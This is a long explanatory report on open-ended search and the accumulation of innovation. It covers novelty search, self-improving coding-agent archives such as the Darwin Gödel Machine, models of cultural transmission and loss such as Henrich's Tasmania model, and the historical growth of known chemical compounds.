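A maze is a favourable case because a robot can end up in only a limited number of places. If each of two coordinates has ten distinguishable values, there are 100 possible outcomes. With eight such measurements there are 100 million, and nearly all of them may be useless. The student paper *NOVELEAT* lists large search spaces as a weakness of the method. The experimenters also have to decide what counts as different. Final position is a helpful choice for a robot that has to get somewhere. A search for new patterns of wheel movement could instead keep finding patterns that make the robot crash.

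### The pictures on Picbreeder

On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of mutated variants. They could save the results for other visitors to breed further. One line of descent led to a convincing picture of a skull. Its ancestors did not look like skulls, and people had kept them because they were interesting in other ways.

Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley later tried to evolve such pictures again with a program that favoured resemblance to the finished picture. *NOVELEAT* reports that the program could not match the originals and gave poor results even after 30,000 generations. A better measure of resemblance would not have helped, because it would have rejected the ancestors that did not look like skulls even more strongly.

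Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after visitors had already found them, so their experiment doesn't show that undirected search is a good way to reach a target chosen in advance. The visitors had not been trying to make the skull, and a new group would probably not make it either, though they would make other good pictures. The experiment does show that resemblance is a poor guide to a distant target, and that people can find interesting things without a target.

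### When a distant goal gets in the way

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it can guide the search. The experiments support this. Measuring closeness to the maze exit or the skull misled the search, and rewarding EQU gave it no guidance because an organism with half the necessary machinery earned no more from EQU than one with none.

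But well-chosen intermediate goals can solve the problem in both kinds of case. In Avida, the experimenters set eight simpler functions as goals, and nearly half the populations reached EQU. A few markers along the correct route would likewise get the robots through a maze. Arthur and Polak's simulation also reached large adders sooner with a short, well-chosen list of needs.

Choosing such goals requires knowing the route, as Arthur and Polak did. The case for novelty is strongest where nobody knows it. Avida is an intermediate case. Lenski and colleagues knew that NANDs can make all nine functions, but they did not have to know which functions a population would use, because they rewarded many at once.

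### AI systems that build on an archive

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody could build a practical version until capable AI agents arrived. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests changes to its code instead of proving that they will help.

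The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each iteration, it picks an agent from an archive. High scores and few working offspring make an agent more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code, but not the language model. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

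The table shows the best results after 80 iterations on two coding benchmarks, with the scores of the starting agent for comparison.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |

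Removing the archive eliminates nearly all the improvement, partly because the system can then no longer go back after a bad change. The version that always modifies the best agent can go back, and it achieves about two-thirds of the full gain on both benchmarks. Branching from apparently inferior agents therefore accounts for only the remaining third.

That figure of a third is not very reliable. On Polyglot it amounts to four of the 50 test tasks, although three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent also gives some support, because it includes two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents.

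A successor also lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They ran each version five times. The table gives median scores on new test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
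|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0 (0–0.560) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Fixed procedure for making improvements | 0 (0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

Much of the very large gap for paper decisions may reflect whether a run solved a formatting problem. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and even random guesses in the right format would have scored well above zero. The robot task is more informative, although its intervals are wide and removing the archive again removed the ability to go back.

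The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, tries to judge stepping stones by what they lead to. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants. The system can therefore keep developing an agent that does badly on the test if that agent's offspring do well. It has this evidence only after the offspring exist, so it still has to try some agents without it.

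AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a stored population of programs to find better ones for mathematics and engineering. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model modifies some of the better programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices and at packing spheres around a central sphere when its developers made the model start from the same initial program every time.

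*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and tests how it should use its population. In a test of packing 26 circles into a square, a plain evolutionary search needed more than twice as many trials to match the full system. In another comparison, versions that showed the model other solutions for inspiration beat AlphaEvolve's result, while versions that relied only on a program's own line of descent did not. This suggests that a population is useful for combining ideas as well as for returning to earlier versions.

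All these systems need a score to guide them, and finding one can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. The people who set up the search had taken over some of its work of finding stepping stones.

### What parallel populations can speed up

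Running more populations makes success more likely. If each has a 46% chance of evolving EQU, as in the experiment with all nine rewards, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of ten populations evolves it. More attempts can also shorten the waits between steps. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the 111 steps took about 4,400 generations at the original organism's speed, or one step every 40 generations. If each step had come as soon as it was possible, one per generation, the same path would have taken 111 generations.

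To shorten the path further, several mutations must happen in the same copy. A particular change to a particular instruction occurs in about one copy in 10,000. Two particular changes occur together in about one copy in 100 million. The table applies this to a path of 16 mutations, the smallest number that could have produced EQU. (These are new calculations, which ignore other copying errors.)

| Mutations per generation | Generations | Copies needed in each generation |
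|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 million |
| 4 | 4 | 10¹⁶ |
| 16 | 1 | 10⁶⁴ |

Halving the number of generations requires squaring the number of copies, so even a vast increase in copying soon stops helping. The table's figures also depend on someone immediately making thousands of copies of each successful mutant. A mutant that has to reproduce on its own, doubling every generation, needs about 14 generations to reach 10,000 copies.

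Separate populations would also gain from exchanging the functions they evolve. The organisms in the 2003 experiment reproduced asexually, so a program that performed XOR could not recombine with one that performed NOR. Lenski and colleagues suggest that sex might speed up the evolution of complex features by joining functions from different lineages.

Outside knowledge can sometimes shorten a path more efficiently than extra copies can. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared versions of a program search with and without access to published research. In a circle-packing task, the best program appeared in the fourth generation with access and in the tenth without it, and the program found with access was better. In a task predicting molecular properties, however, the search without access stalled after one generation, while the search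 with access kept improving until the fifth.

The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run its 80 SWE-bench iterations, two at a time, so each iteration lasted about eight hours. With enough machines, every agent in the archive could produce and test many offspring at once. A line of ten successive versions would still take more than three days, unless the machines also sped up each round of editing and testing.

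## Cumulative culture and the loss of knowledge

The Darwin Gödel Machine could return to an old agent because its archive kept every version that still worked. For most of history people had no such archive, so a skill survived only as long as people kept learning it from others who had it.

Anthropologists and biologists use the term *cumulative culture* for the process by which people build on what earlier generations learned, producing tools and skills that no single person could have invented. In their models, people can lose a technology that they still need because nobody learned it properly. The TAP equation also removes things, but at a fixed rate whatever people do. Obsolescence differs too, because it removes technologies that people have already replaced.

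### How long a skill lasts

*Transmission fidelity* is the probability or accuracy with which a learner acquires an existing skill. Suppose one expert in each generation trains one apprentice. The skill lasts ten generations on average if the apprentice succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 generations if the success rate is 99%.

People have more time to build on a skill that lasts longer. Suppose that in each generation there is a 5% chance that someone turns the skill into a new one. A skill that lasts ten generations then leads to half a new skill on average, and one that lasts 100 generations leads to five. The stock of skills shrinks in the first case and grows in the second, so a modest change in how faithfully skills are passed on can determine whether a culture accumulates them.

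Extra learners make the difference much larger. If each expert generation has three apprentices, and any of them can learn from any surviving expert, the skill disappears only when all three fail. It then lasts 1,000 generations at 90% fidelity and a million at 99%. Complicated technologies are more fragile. If a single apprentice has to master ten separate skills to make a boat, boat-building lasts about one and a half generations at 90% fidelity per skill and about ten at 99%. (These are new calculations.)

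*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulates how brains and social learning evolve together, and also finds a threshold for fidelity. If social learning was already widespread, it evolved further under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%, but if most individuals started out learning on their own, fidelity had to be close to 100%.

### Invention against loss

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared loss with several kinds of discovery. They simulated societies that gain and lose traits, meaning skills, tools or customs that people learn from each other. Each society starts with two of ten simple traits. One of four events then happens, with fixed probabilities that add up to one:

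- Invention adds another of the ten simple traits.
- Combination joins two traits to make a new one.
- Modification produces a new variant of a trait.
- Loss removes a trait, and less useful traits are more likely to go.

A combination is about as useful as the better of its two parts, and a variant is about as useful as the original, with some random variation either way. Lewis and Laland simulated ten societies for each set of probabilities, and each run lasted 5,000 events.

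They then combined the number, complexity and usefulness of each society's traits into a single score. Taken separately, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in this score, the combination rate 30% and the modification rate 10%. (The percentages overlap because raising one probability means lowering others.) Invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only if losses made up at most half of all events, and it accumulated far more at 40% than at 50%.

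This threshold is mostly arithmetic. Each event adds at most one trait or removes one, so if most events are losses, a society's stock of traits has to shrink. The weak effect of invention also follows largely from the set-up, because invention can supply only ten traits. Two of the published examples, both with a loss rate of 40%, show this.

| Invention | Combination | Modification | Loss | Number of traits |
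|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% | levels off |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | grows exponentially |

In the first row, combination and modification add 30 traits per hundred events, while loss removes 40. Invention can make up the difference only while some of the ten simple traits are missing. In the second row, combination and modification add 50. The growth is exponential because Lewis and Laland assumed here that societies with more traits have more events per year. They found similar results with 20 simple traits, which is also a fixed limit.

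The importance of loss is better supported. When Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently, loss still mattered most, though modification now mattered more than combination. Modification also protects against loss, because a society that loses one version of a tool may still have another.

The paper's title extends its finding about loss to fidelity. Less accurate learning makes traits disappear sooner, so Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity instead of simulating individual learners. They noted that nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species or for different ways of learning.

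### Copying the most skilled person

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how many learners a society needs to maintain a skill. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better than the expert through luck or experiment. In the model, α is the gap between the expert's skill and the learners' most common result, and β is how widely their results vary.

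The results follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the most common level of skill is m, the chance that a learner ends up below some level x is

exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β)).

The average of this distribution is m + 0.577β. The chance that all N learners end up below x is the same expression raised to the power N. This gives the original formula again, with m replaced by m + β ln N, so the best of the N learners has an expected skill of m + β(0.577 + ln N). The next generation copies that person and typically falls short by α. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

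−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill improves if this is positive and deteriorates if it is negative. The break-even number of learners is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The table gives the change per generation in units of β.

| α/β | Break-even number of learners | Change with 800 learners | Change with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| 7 | about 620 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| 8 | about 1,700 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
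| 9 | about 4,500 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| 10 | about 12,400 | −2.7 | −1.1 |

A larger population helps for the same reason that more draws raise the best result in Jones's model. Variation also helps, because the more learners' mistakes differ, the more likely one of them is to be an improvement.

If α and β never changed, skill would rise or fall forever. A more realistic assumption is that α/β rises as a skill becomes more advanced. Skill would then settle where α/β equals 0.577 + ln N, which is about 7.3 for 800 learners and 8.9 for 4,000.

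### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle in the archaeology of Tasmania. People probably walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People across the strait in mainland Australia had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

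Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by 15 to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, and warm sewn clothing may have disappeared with them. Stone tools became somewhat finer. In the model, a fall in the number of learners can make some skills decline while others keep improving. With α/β at 7, a fall from 4,000 to 800 learners only slows improvement, but with α/β at 8 the same fall turns improvement into decline.

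Henrich estimates that about 800 of the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact were learners of any one skill. The rising sea had cut them off from mainland groups and halved the available land.

Some archaeologists argue instead that Tasmanians dropped tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, where the climate is similar or harsher, made bone tools, bows, nets and sewn capes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. About 5,500 Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging groups.

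These comparisons make the climate explanation less likely, but they don't test the formula, because nobody has measured α or β for any of these skills. Some of the archaeology is also uncertain. Henrich originally counted fishing among the clearest losses, but the old fish bones may have come from seals' stomachs.

### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) strongly criticized the model's assumptions about learning in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They cite field studies in which children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. In simulations where everyone learned from a parent or copied the majority, a larger population did not produce greater skill.

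They also doubt that a decline in skill forces people to simplify. If a group that used to net 100 fish a day now nets 90, it may accept the smaller catch, practise more, or trade for food instead of giving up nets. The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich treats a skill as complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used a definition by the economist Herbert Simon, based on how far the parts of a thing depend on each other, and found that population size then has a much smaller effect.

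In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the original paper already allowed for learning from parents. That paper multiplies the whole change in skill by p, the share of learners who copy the best person rather than their parents. Skill then rises or falls more slowly, but the break-even population stays the same.

That answer works only if children match their parents' skill on average. If copying a parent is as error-prone as copying the best person, the change becomes

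−α + β(0.577 + p ln N).

With α/β at 8 and half the learners copying their parents, the break-even population is about 2.8 million instead of 1,700 (calculated for this report). The outcome therefore depends on how many people eventually learn from someone better than their parents. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that many do, including among the Aka, a foraging people whose learners turn to great hunters and prestigious shamans.

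The evidence from toolkits is mixed. According to a review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, more than two-thirds of tests had not supported the population-size hypothesis, and among hunter-gatherers the risk of running out of resources predicted complex toolkits better than population size did. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

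Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies count everyone in a group, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, including people in neighbouring groups. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute until someone measures those connections. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenters decide who can learn from whom. An overview, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, reports more accumulation in larger groups and when people can teach or use language. These experiments support the mechanism but do not show that it caused the losses in Tasmania.

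### The rising cost of catching up

Even perfect learning takes time. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* argues that the time and effort of learning limit how much culture people can maintain when transmission is poor. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi argued more broadly in 2011 that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to spend more time and effort acquiring it, until none is left for adding to it.

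Suppose an inventor has 40 working years and needs a tenth of a year to learn each existing invention. When there are 200 inventions, the inventor spends 20 years learning and has 20 left for new work. When there are 360, only four years remain, and at 400 progress stops. Ten times as many inventors would reach 400 sooner but could not go beyond it. Teaching twice as fast would raise the limit to 800.

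This is a harsher form of the burden of knowledge in Agrawal and colleagues' model, because here everyone has to learn everything. People can avoid that by specialising. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo, use 32 medicinal plants, but *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* notes that no individual knew all of them. Later inventors can also use a finished component without learning how to make it, as with the atomic clocks in GPS. But specialists still have to meet before anyone can combine what they know.

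### Why too much contact can hurt

Frequent contact protects knowledge from loss, but it can also leave everyone knowing the same things. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, using a computer game in which 144 players developed a remedy for a virtual virus.

Players started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time, which allowed 56 different mixtures. One of these mixtures produced a new ingredient, A1, and another produced B1. Players could use A1 to find A2 and then A3, or B1 to find B2 and then B3. To get further on either path, they needed both A3 and B3.

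The players formed 24 groups of six, and each player had 72 turns. In 12 groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each turn. In the other 12, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 turns. After that, players alternated in visiting other pairs, and each visit lasted three turns.

| Ingredients found | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
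|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average their remedies stopped improving by turn 35. Players usually adopted a better ingredient within two turns of its discovery, so the whole group followed whichever path gave better results first. Separate pairs could take different paths, but in three of the 12 groups all three pairs took the same one. This is the proportion expected if each pair chose between the two paths at random.

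An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference in results to the task. Mason and Watts had players search a map and let them jump to any point on it at any time. In the remedy game, players could not reach the fourth level without completing both paths. Variety matters more when a discovery has several prerequisites that take time to develop.

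The game favored small groups because players could easily copy ingredients and never forgot them. Outside the laboratory, two people working alone could easily lose a skill. Derex and Boyd therefore expect some intermediate amount of contact to be best. A later model in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) supports this.

*Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes a similar trade-off in a simulation where the links between people change as they learn. Better-connected groups became more proficient at fewer things. Proficiency rose abruptly once people had about five links each.

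### When a society cannot afford its technology

In Winters and Charbonneau's model of open-ended evolution, a society can run out of resources and stop developing even if nobody forgets anything. They report that about 98% of their runs ended this way. At most 11.4% of societies lasted the full 10,000 generations under any one combination of settings.

Simple societies were especially vulnerable to mistakes. A society whose ten digits of technology all match its ten digits of needs has resources of 10, and one wrong digit reduces them to 8. With 1,000 digits, one wrong digit reduces resources from 1,000 to 998. Every society began with only two digits and a reserve of 100, so most failed before they were complex enough to absorb mistakes.

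Extra resources would not have saved all of the societies. When societies adopted 99% of proposed changes, whether or not the changes helped, every run failed, and more resources would mainly have led to more random changes.

### More learners or faster learning

Having many inventors can make up for some forgetting, but only inefficiently. In Henrich's model, maintaining a skill with α/β = 20 takes about 270 million learners, all of whom must be able to find and copy the most skilled person. If better teaching or written instructions halved α, about 12,400 learners would be enough.

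More learners also bring diminishing returns in speed. Take a skill with α/β at 8, and suppose that people need to improve it by 100 times β. The next table holds α and β constant and compares two lengths of training. (These are new calculations.)

| Learners | Generations needed | Time if training takes 20 years | Time if training takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 115 | 2,300 years | 115 years |
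| 4 million | 13 | 260 years | 13 years |
| 4 billion | 7 | 140 years | 7 years |

A millionfold increase in learners shortens the wait about 17-fold, slightly less than cutting the training time from 20 years to one would. Each tenfold increase adds only 2.3β to the gain per generation. The next generation must learn the latest improvement before building on it, so the time needed to learn earlier results is the serial constraint in these models. Specialists can shorten the wait by learning only the part they intend to improve.

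## Two centuries of new chemical compounds

Chemists lose far less knowledge than the societies in these models, because they publish how they made each compound. Restrepo (2022) points out in *Chemical space* that any chemist with the right equipment can make a published compound again, so the number of known compounds can never fall. Chemists make most new compounds from earlier ones, and each first report has a date. These reports are probably the longest measured record of people searching through combinations.

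### Counting compounds since 1800

Much of this record is in Reaxys, a commercial database. It merges two old handbooks, Gmelin's for inorganic chemistry and Beilstein's for organic chemistry, with reports from journals and patents. In *Exploration of the chemical space and its three historical regimes* (2019), Eugenio Llanos, Guillermo Restrepo and colleagues took from it the substances in all single-step reactions that academic journals reported between 1800 and 2015. They counted how many appeared for the first time each year. Restrepo gives the curve that best fits these counts as

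s = 51.85 × e^(0.04324(t − 1800)),

where s is the number of new substances in year t. (The printed formula has 10 in place of e, but only e gives the growth rate that Restrepo states.) The number grows by 4.4% a year and doubles every 16 years. The curve gives 52 new substances in 1800, about 3,900 in 1900 and about 565,000 in 2015. On this curve, chemists reported as many new substances in 2015 alone as in all the years from 1800 to 1941.

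Growth was steady over decades but not from year to year. Output in a typical year was about 40% above the growth curve or 30% below it. Leal, Llanos and colleagues (2022) report in *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s* that output fell from 300 new substances in 1842 to 163 in 1846, compared with the 379 that the curve gives for 1846.

Other counts give somewhat different rates. Restrepo cites an earlier hand count from printed handbooks that found growth of 5.5% a year. The chemist Bartosz Grzybowski and co-workers counted only organic compounds and found growth of 8.3% a year from 1850 to 1900 and 4.4% afterwards. Restrepo attributes the faster early growth to the omission of inorganic compounds, which made up much of chemistry before 1860. Organic chemistry was growing quickly from a small base, and the growth rate for all compounds settled at the organic rate once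 nearly all new compounds were organic.

### Three regimes and two wars

Llanos and colleagues also measured how much output changed each year, using the change in the logarithm of s. These changes became smaller in two fairly sudden steps, which divide the record into three regimes.

| Regime | Period | Yearly jumps | New compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-organic | 1800–1860 | largest | highest share of metal compounds, though carbon and hydrogen already dominate |
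| Organic | 1861–1980 | smaller | 90% contain carbon and hydrogen by 1880 |
| Organometallic | 1981–2015 | smallest | mostly organic, with more compounds of silicon and platinum metals |

More than half of new substances already came from synthesis in the early nineteenth century, although a reader might infer from the names that synthesis began with the second regime. The share was close to 100% by 1900 and is about 95% today.

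Restrepo suggests that early output fluctuated because there were so few chemists that a setback in one laboratory affected the total. That would explain why the fluctuations shrank gradually as the profession grew, but not why they shrank suddenly on two occasions. Jost and Restrepo (2023), in *Self-reinforcing mechanisms driving the evolution of the chemical space*, connect the change in 1860 with structural theory, which describes how atoms are joined in a molecule and let chemists plan new compounds instead of finding them by chance. They attribute the change around 1980 to a shift in technology. Restrepo mentions computers and better instruments as candidates, but considers the cause unknown.

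A change in record-keeping may also have contributed. According to the University of Texas Libraries, Gmelin's handbook supplied the historical data on inorganic and metal-organic compounds only up to 1975, five years before the third regime begins.

The First World War set the yearly output of new compounds back 37 years, and the Second World War set it back 16. On the long-run curve, a 37-year setback cuts output to about a fifth, and a 16-year setback cuts it to half. Restrepo attributes the difference to the concentration of research and industry around Germany before 1914, after which other countries built up their own. The wars also changed what chemists made. Arsenic compounds surged during the First World War, perhaps because of research on chemical weapons.

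Neither war changed the long-run growth rate, and output caught up afterwards. If output depended only on the number of compounds already known, a war that stopped discovery for four years would leave chemistry permanently four years behind. The quick recovery suggests that the wars took away chemists, laboratories and materials but left plenty of possible compounds to discover, and that discovery resumed at its old level once the people and equipment were back.

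### The same starting materials

Chemists search only a narrow part of the space open to them. They most often combine two starting materials. *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* describes the usual method as the *fixed substrate approach*, in which one starting material is a compound whose behaviour chemists know well and the other is new. The well-known ones come from a small set of *toolkit compounds*, such as acetic anhydride, methyl iodide and formaldehyde. Acetic anhydride has been among the ten most used starting materials since 1880 and the most used since 1940.

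The most popular starting materials have each taken part in about 70,000 reactions. Most other compounds seldom appear in another reaction after chemists first make them. In the terms used for technologies, nearly every new compound is a successful combination, but very few become important components.

Chemists are also conservative about reactions. Restrepo reports that Grzybowski's group sorted the reactions in Reaxys into classes and found that the number of new classes grew at most linearly between 1900 and 2016. Reactions in the most popular class join a carboxylic acid to an amine to make an amide. Chemists have thus used a slowly growing set of methods to make an exponentially growing number of compounds, much as a linear rise in technology codes accompanied an exponential rise in US patents. However, the methods have become more powerful. Grzybowski told Chemistry World that reactions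 with several stages or several ingredients are gaining popularity, and that chemists now need fewer steps to build difficult structures.

Molecular frameworks, the rings and connecting chains that form a molecule's backbone, show a similar pattern. Restrepo cites Lipkus and co-workers' analysis of organic compounds from 2009 to 2018, in which a framework's chance of being used again was proportional to how often chemists had already reported it. Repeated colours in the urn model follow the same rule. The rule does not fully fit starting materials, because statistical tests rejected the power law that simple models of this kind predict for their use.

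Structural variety has kept growing despite these narrow habits. CAS's *innovation in small molecule discovery accelerating* reports that innovation in frameworks has sped up, contrary to fears of stagnation. The number of new frameworks can rise even while most new compounds still use old ones.

### Known and possible compounds

Chemists estimate how many compounds are possible in two ways. For small molecules, a computer can list every way of joining the atoms and filter out structures that break physical rules. The list would be too long for larger molecules, so chemists estimate its length.

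| Set of compounds | Number | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Structures in Reaxys | 56 million | journals and patents |
| Molecules of up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur and halogens | 166.4 billion | computer listing |
| Molecules lighter than 1,000 daltons made from a few common elements | 10²⁰⁰ | estimate from the 1990s |
| Those of the 10²⁰⁰ that might be stable | 10¹⁸⁰ | assumes that one in 10²⁰ is stable |

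The first figure comes from *Overview of Reaxys Data* and the second from *Generic Strategies for Chemical Space Exploration* (2013), which describes the database GDB-17. Atom counts in such listings exclude hydrogen. Even if every structure in Reaxys were as small as those in GDB-17, chemists would have reported only about one in 3,000 of the molecules in GDB-17. Many Reaxys structures are larger, so the true share is lower.

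The last two rows are much less certain. Nobody can test the assumption that one structure in 10²⁰ is stable, but the exact number hardly matters for the comparison, because one in 10⁴⁰ would still leave 10¹⁶⁰ molecules. Restrepo calculates that the observable universe could store at most about 10¹²³ bits, too few even to label each molecule. At the historical growth rate, chemists would need another 10,300 years to make 10²⁰⁰ compounds.

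The number of possible molecules also rises very quickly with depth, which *Elucidating the Size of Chemical Space with Assembly Theory* (2026) measures by the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build a molecule when parts already built can be reused. In GDB-13, a computer-generated list of molecules, the number grew faster than exponentially with the index. The result reaches only an index of 4, which limits it to molecules with at most 16 bonds, because each step can at most double the number of bonds. The steps are also abstract joins of molecular fragments, and chemists may have no reaction that can carry them out.

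Chemists explored simple combinations of elements much more thoroughly than complex ones. Leal and colleagues studied the 11,356 substances in their records up to 1868, when chemists had 60 elements to work with. These elements can form about 10¹⁸ sets, or about three billion counting only sets of up to eight elements, the most in any reported compound. Chemists had found compounds for about 23% of the 1,770 possible pairs.

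### How the search shaped the periodic table

The compounds that chemists made also affected what they could learn about the elements. Leal and colleagues treated one element as similar to another if replacing it in the formula of a known compound gave the formula of another known compound. By 1869, chlorine could replace bromine in 52% of bromine's formulas. They computed the most similar elements for each year from 1800 and found that these similarities became much more stable in 1826 and again between 1835 and 1845.

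This suggests that chemists could have drawn up a fairly accurate periodic table in the 1840s, about 25 years before Meyer and Mendeleev did. Disagreement over atomic weights was less of an obstacle than historians had thought. Using the weights that Leopold Gmelin published in 1843, Leal and colleagues recovered about 78% of the similarities of 1868, compared with about 10% using John Dalton's weights of 1810. Like the hourglass, the periodic table may have been in the adjacent possible well before anyone made it.

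But a chemist in the 1840s might well have missed the pattern, which Leal and colleagues found with a computer and already knowing what to look for. Even in 1869 and 1870, when chemists knew far more compounds, Meyer's table included only 62% of the similarities in the data and Mendeleev's 58%.

The growing emphasis on organic chemistry made some similarities between elements easy to see but left others obscure. By 1868, a random sample of 5% of known substances was enough to show that sulphur resembles oxygen. Indium's resemblance to aluminium was visible only in samples of more than 75%, because chemists had made so few indium compounds.

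*The six stages of the convergence of the periodic system* (Bran, Stadler and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 2021 with a somewhat different measure of similarity. About 80% of the similarities from the time of the first periodic tables still hold. Bran and colleagues expect few further changes, partly because chemists keep making the same kinds of compound.

### Growth without blow-up

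In Weitzman's model with free testing and in the TAP equation, growth accelerates as the stock gets larger, because each new thing can combine with all the others. In chemistry the stock grew about 10,000-fold in 215 years while the growth rate stayed roughly the same. Restrepo's curve for all known substances gives about 1,300 in 1800, which is partly an extrapolation, and 13.7 million in 2015. Chemists therefore reported one new substance for every 17,000 possible pairs in 1800, and one for every 170 million in 2015. A model in which every pair has the same chance of success each year would be wrong by a factor of about 10,000. (These are new calculations.)

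The toolkit could explain the missing acceleration. If every pair must include one of k toolkit compounds, a new compound adds only k possible pairs, however many compounds already exist. If a fixed share p of these pairs yields something new, each new compound leads to pk others, so growth can be exponential but no faster.

A shortage of effort would have the same effect, as in the later phase of Weitzman's model, and it probably matters more than chemists' narrow habits. Restrepo notes that the number of chemists has also grown exponentially. Even with those habits, chemists had plenty left to try. A toolkit of 100 compounds and the 18.5 million substances that Restrepo estimates for 2022 would give 1.85 billion pairs. If each pair gave one new compound, chemists would need about 2,400 years to make them all at the pace of 2022.

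The record does not match each year's compounds with the number of chemists making them, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from having more chemists. It also leaves out most failed reactions, so it cannot be used to measure whether the usable share of combinations has changed. Because it counts a compound that nobody ever used again the same as penicillin, exponential growth in compounds does not imply exponential growth in useful ones.

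### Planning syntheses by machine

Artificial intelligence could help chemists make more compounds or a wider variety of them, which are different tasks. *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025) describes Reaxys as an important source of data for planning syntheses. Restrepo warns that programs trained on past reactions reproduce chemists' preferences for certain starting materials and methods. Such programs may find new compounds faster but stay within the same narrow range.

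Grzybowski and co-workers have suggested using robots to repeat many reactions under different conditions and record the failures too. Restrepo estimates that covering a quarter of the known compounds would mean making 4.6 million substances, about five years of chemistry's entire output. The automated experiments in the 2025 survey provide thousands of data points each, still far from that scale. Robots could shorten the five years, though Restrepo also doubts there would be enough starting materials.

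### Seven steps from the toolkit

The number of successive reactions needed to make a compound is a natural measure of its depth. Restrepo describes a division of the reaction network into core compounds, peripheral compounds at most seven steps from the core, and islands that chemists have not made from either group. Seven steps are enough to produce a very large number of compounds. If each of 100 core compounds led to just under six new ones, each of those led to as many again, and so on, the seventh step would produce about 18.5 million.

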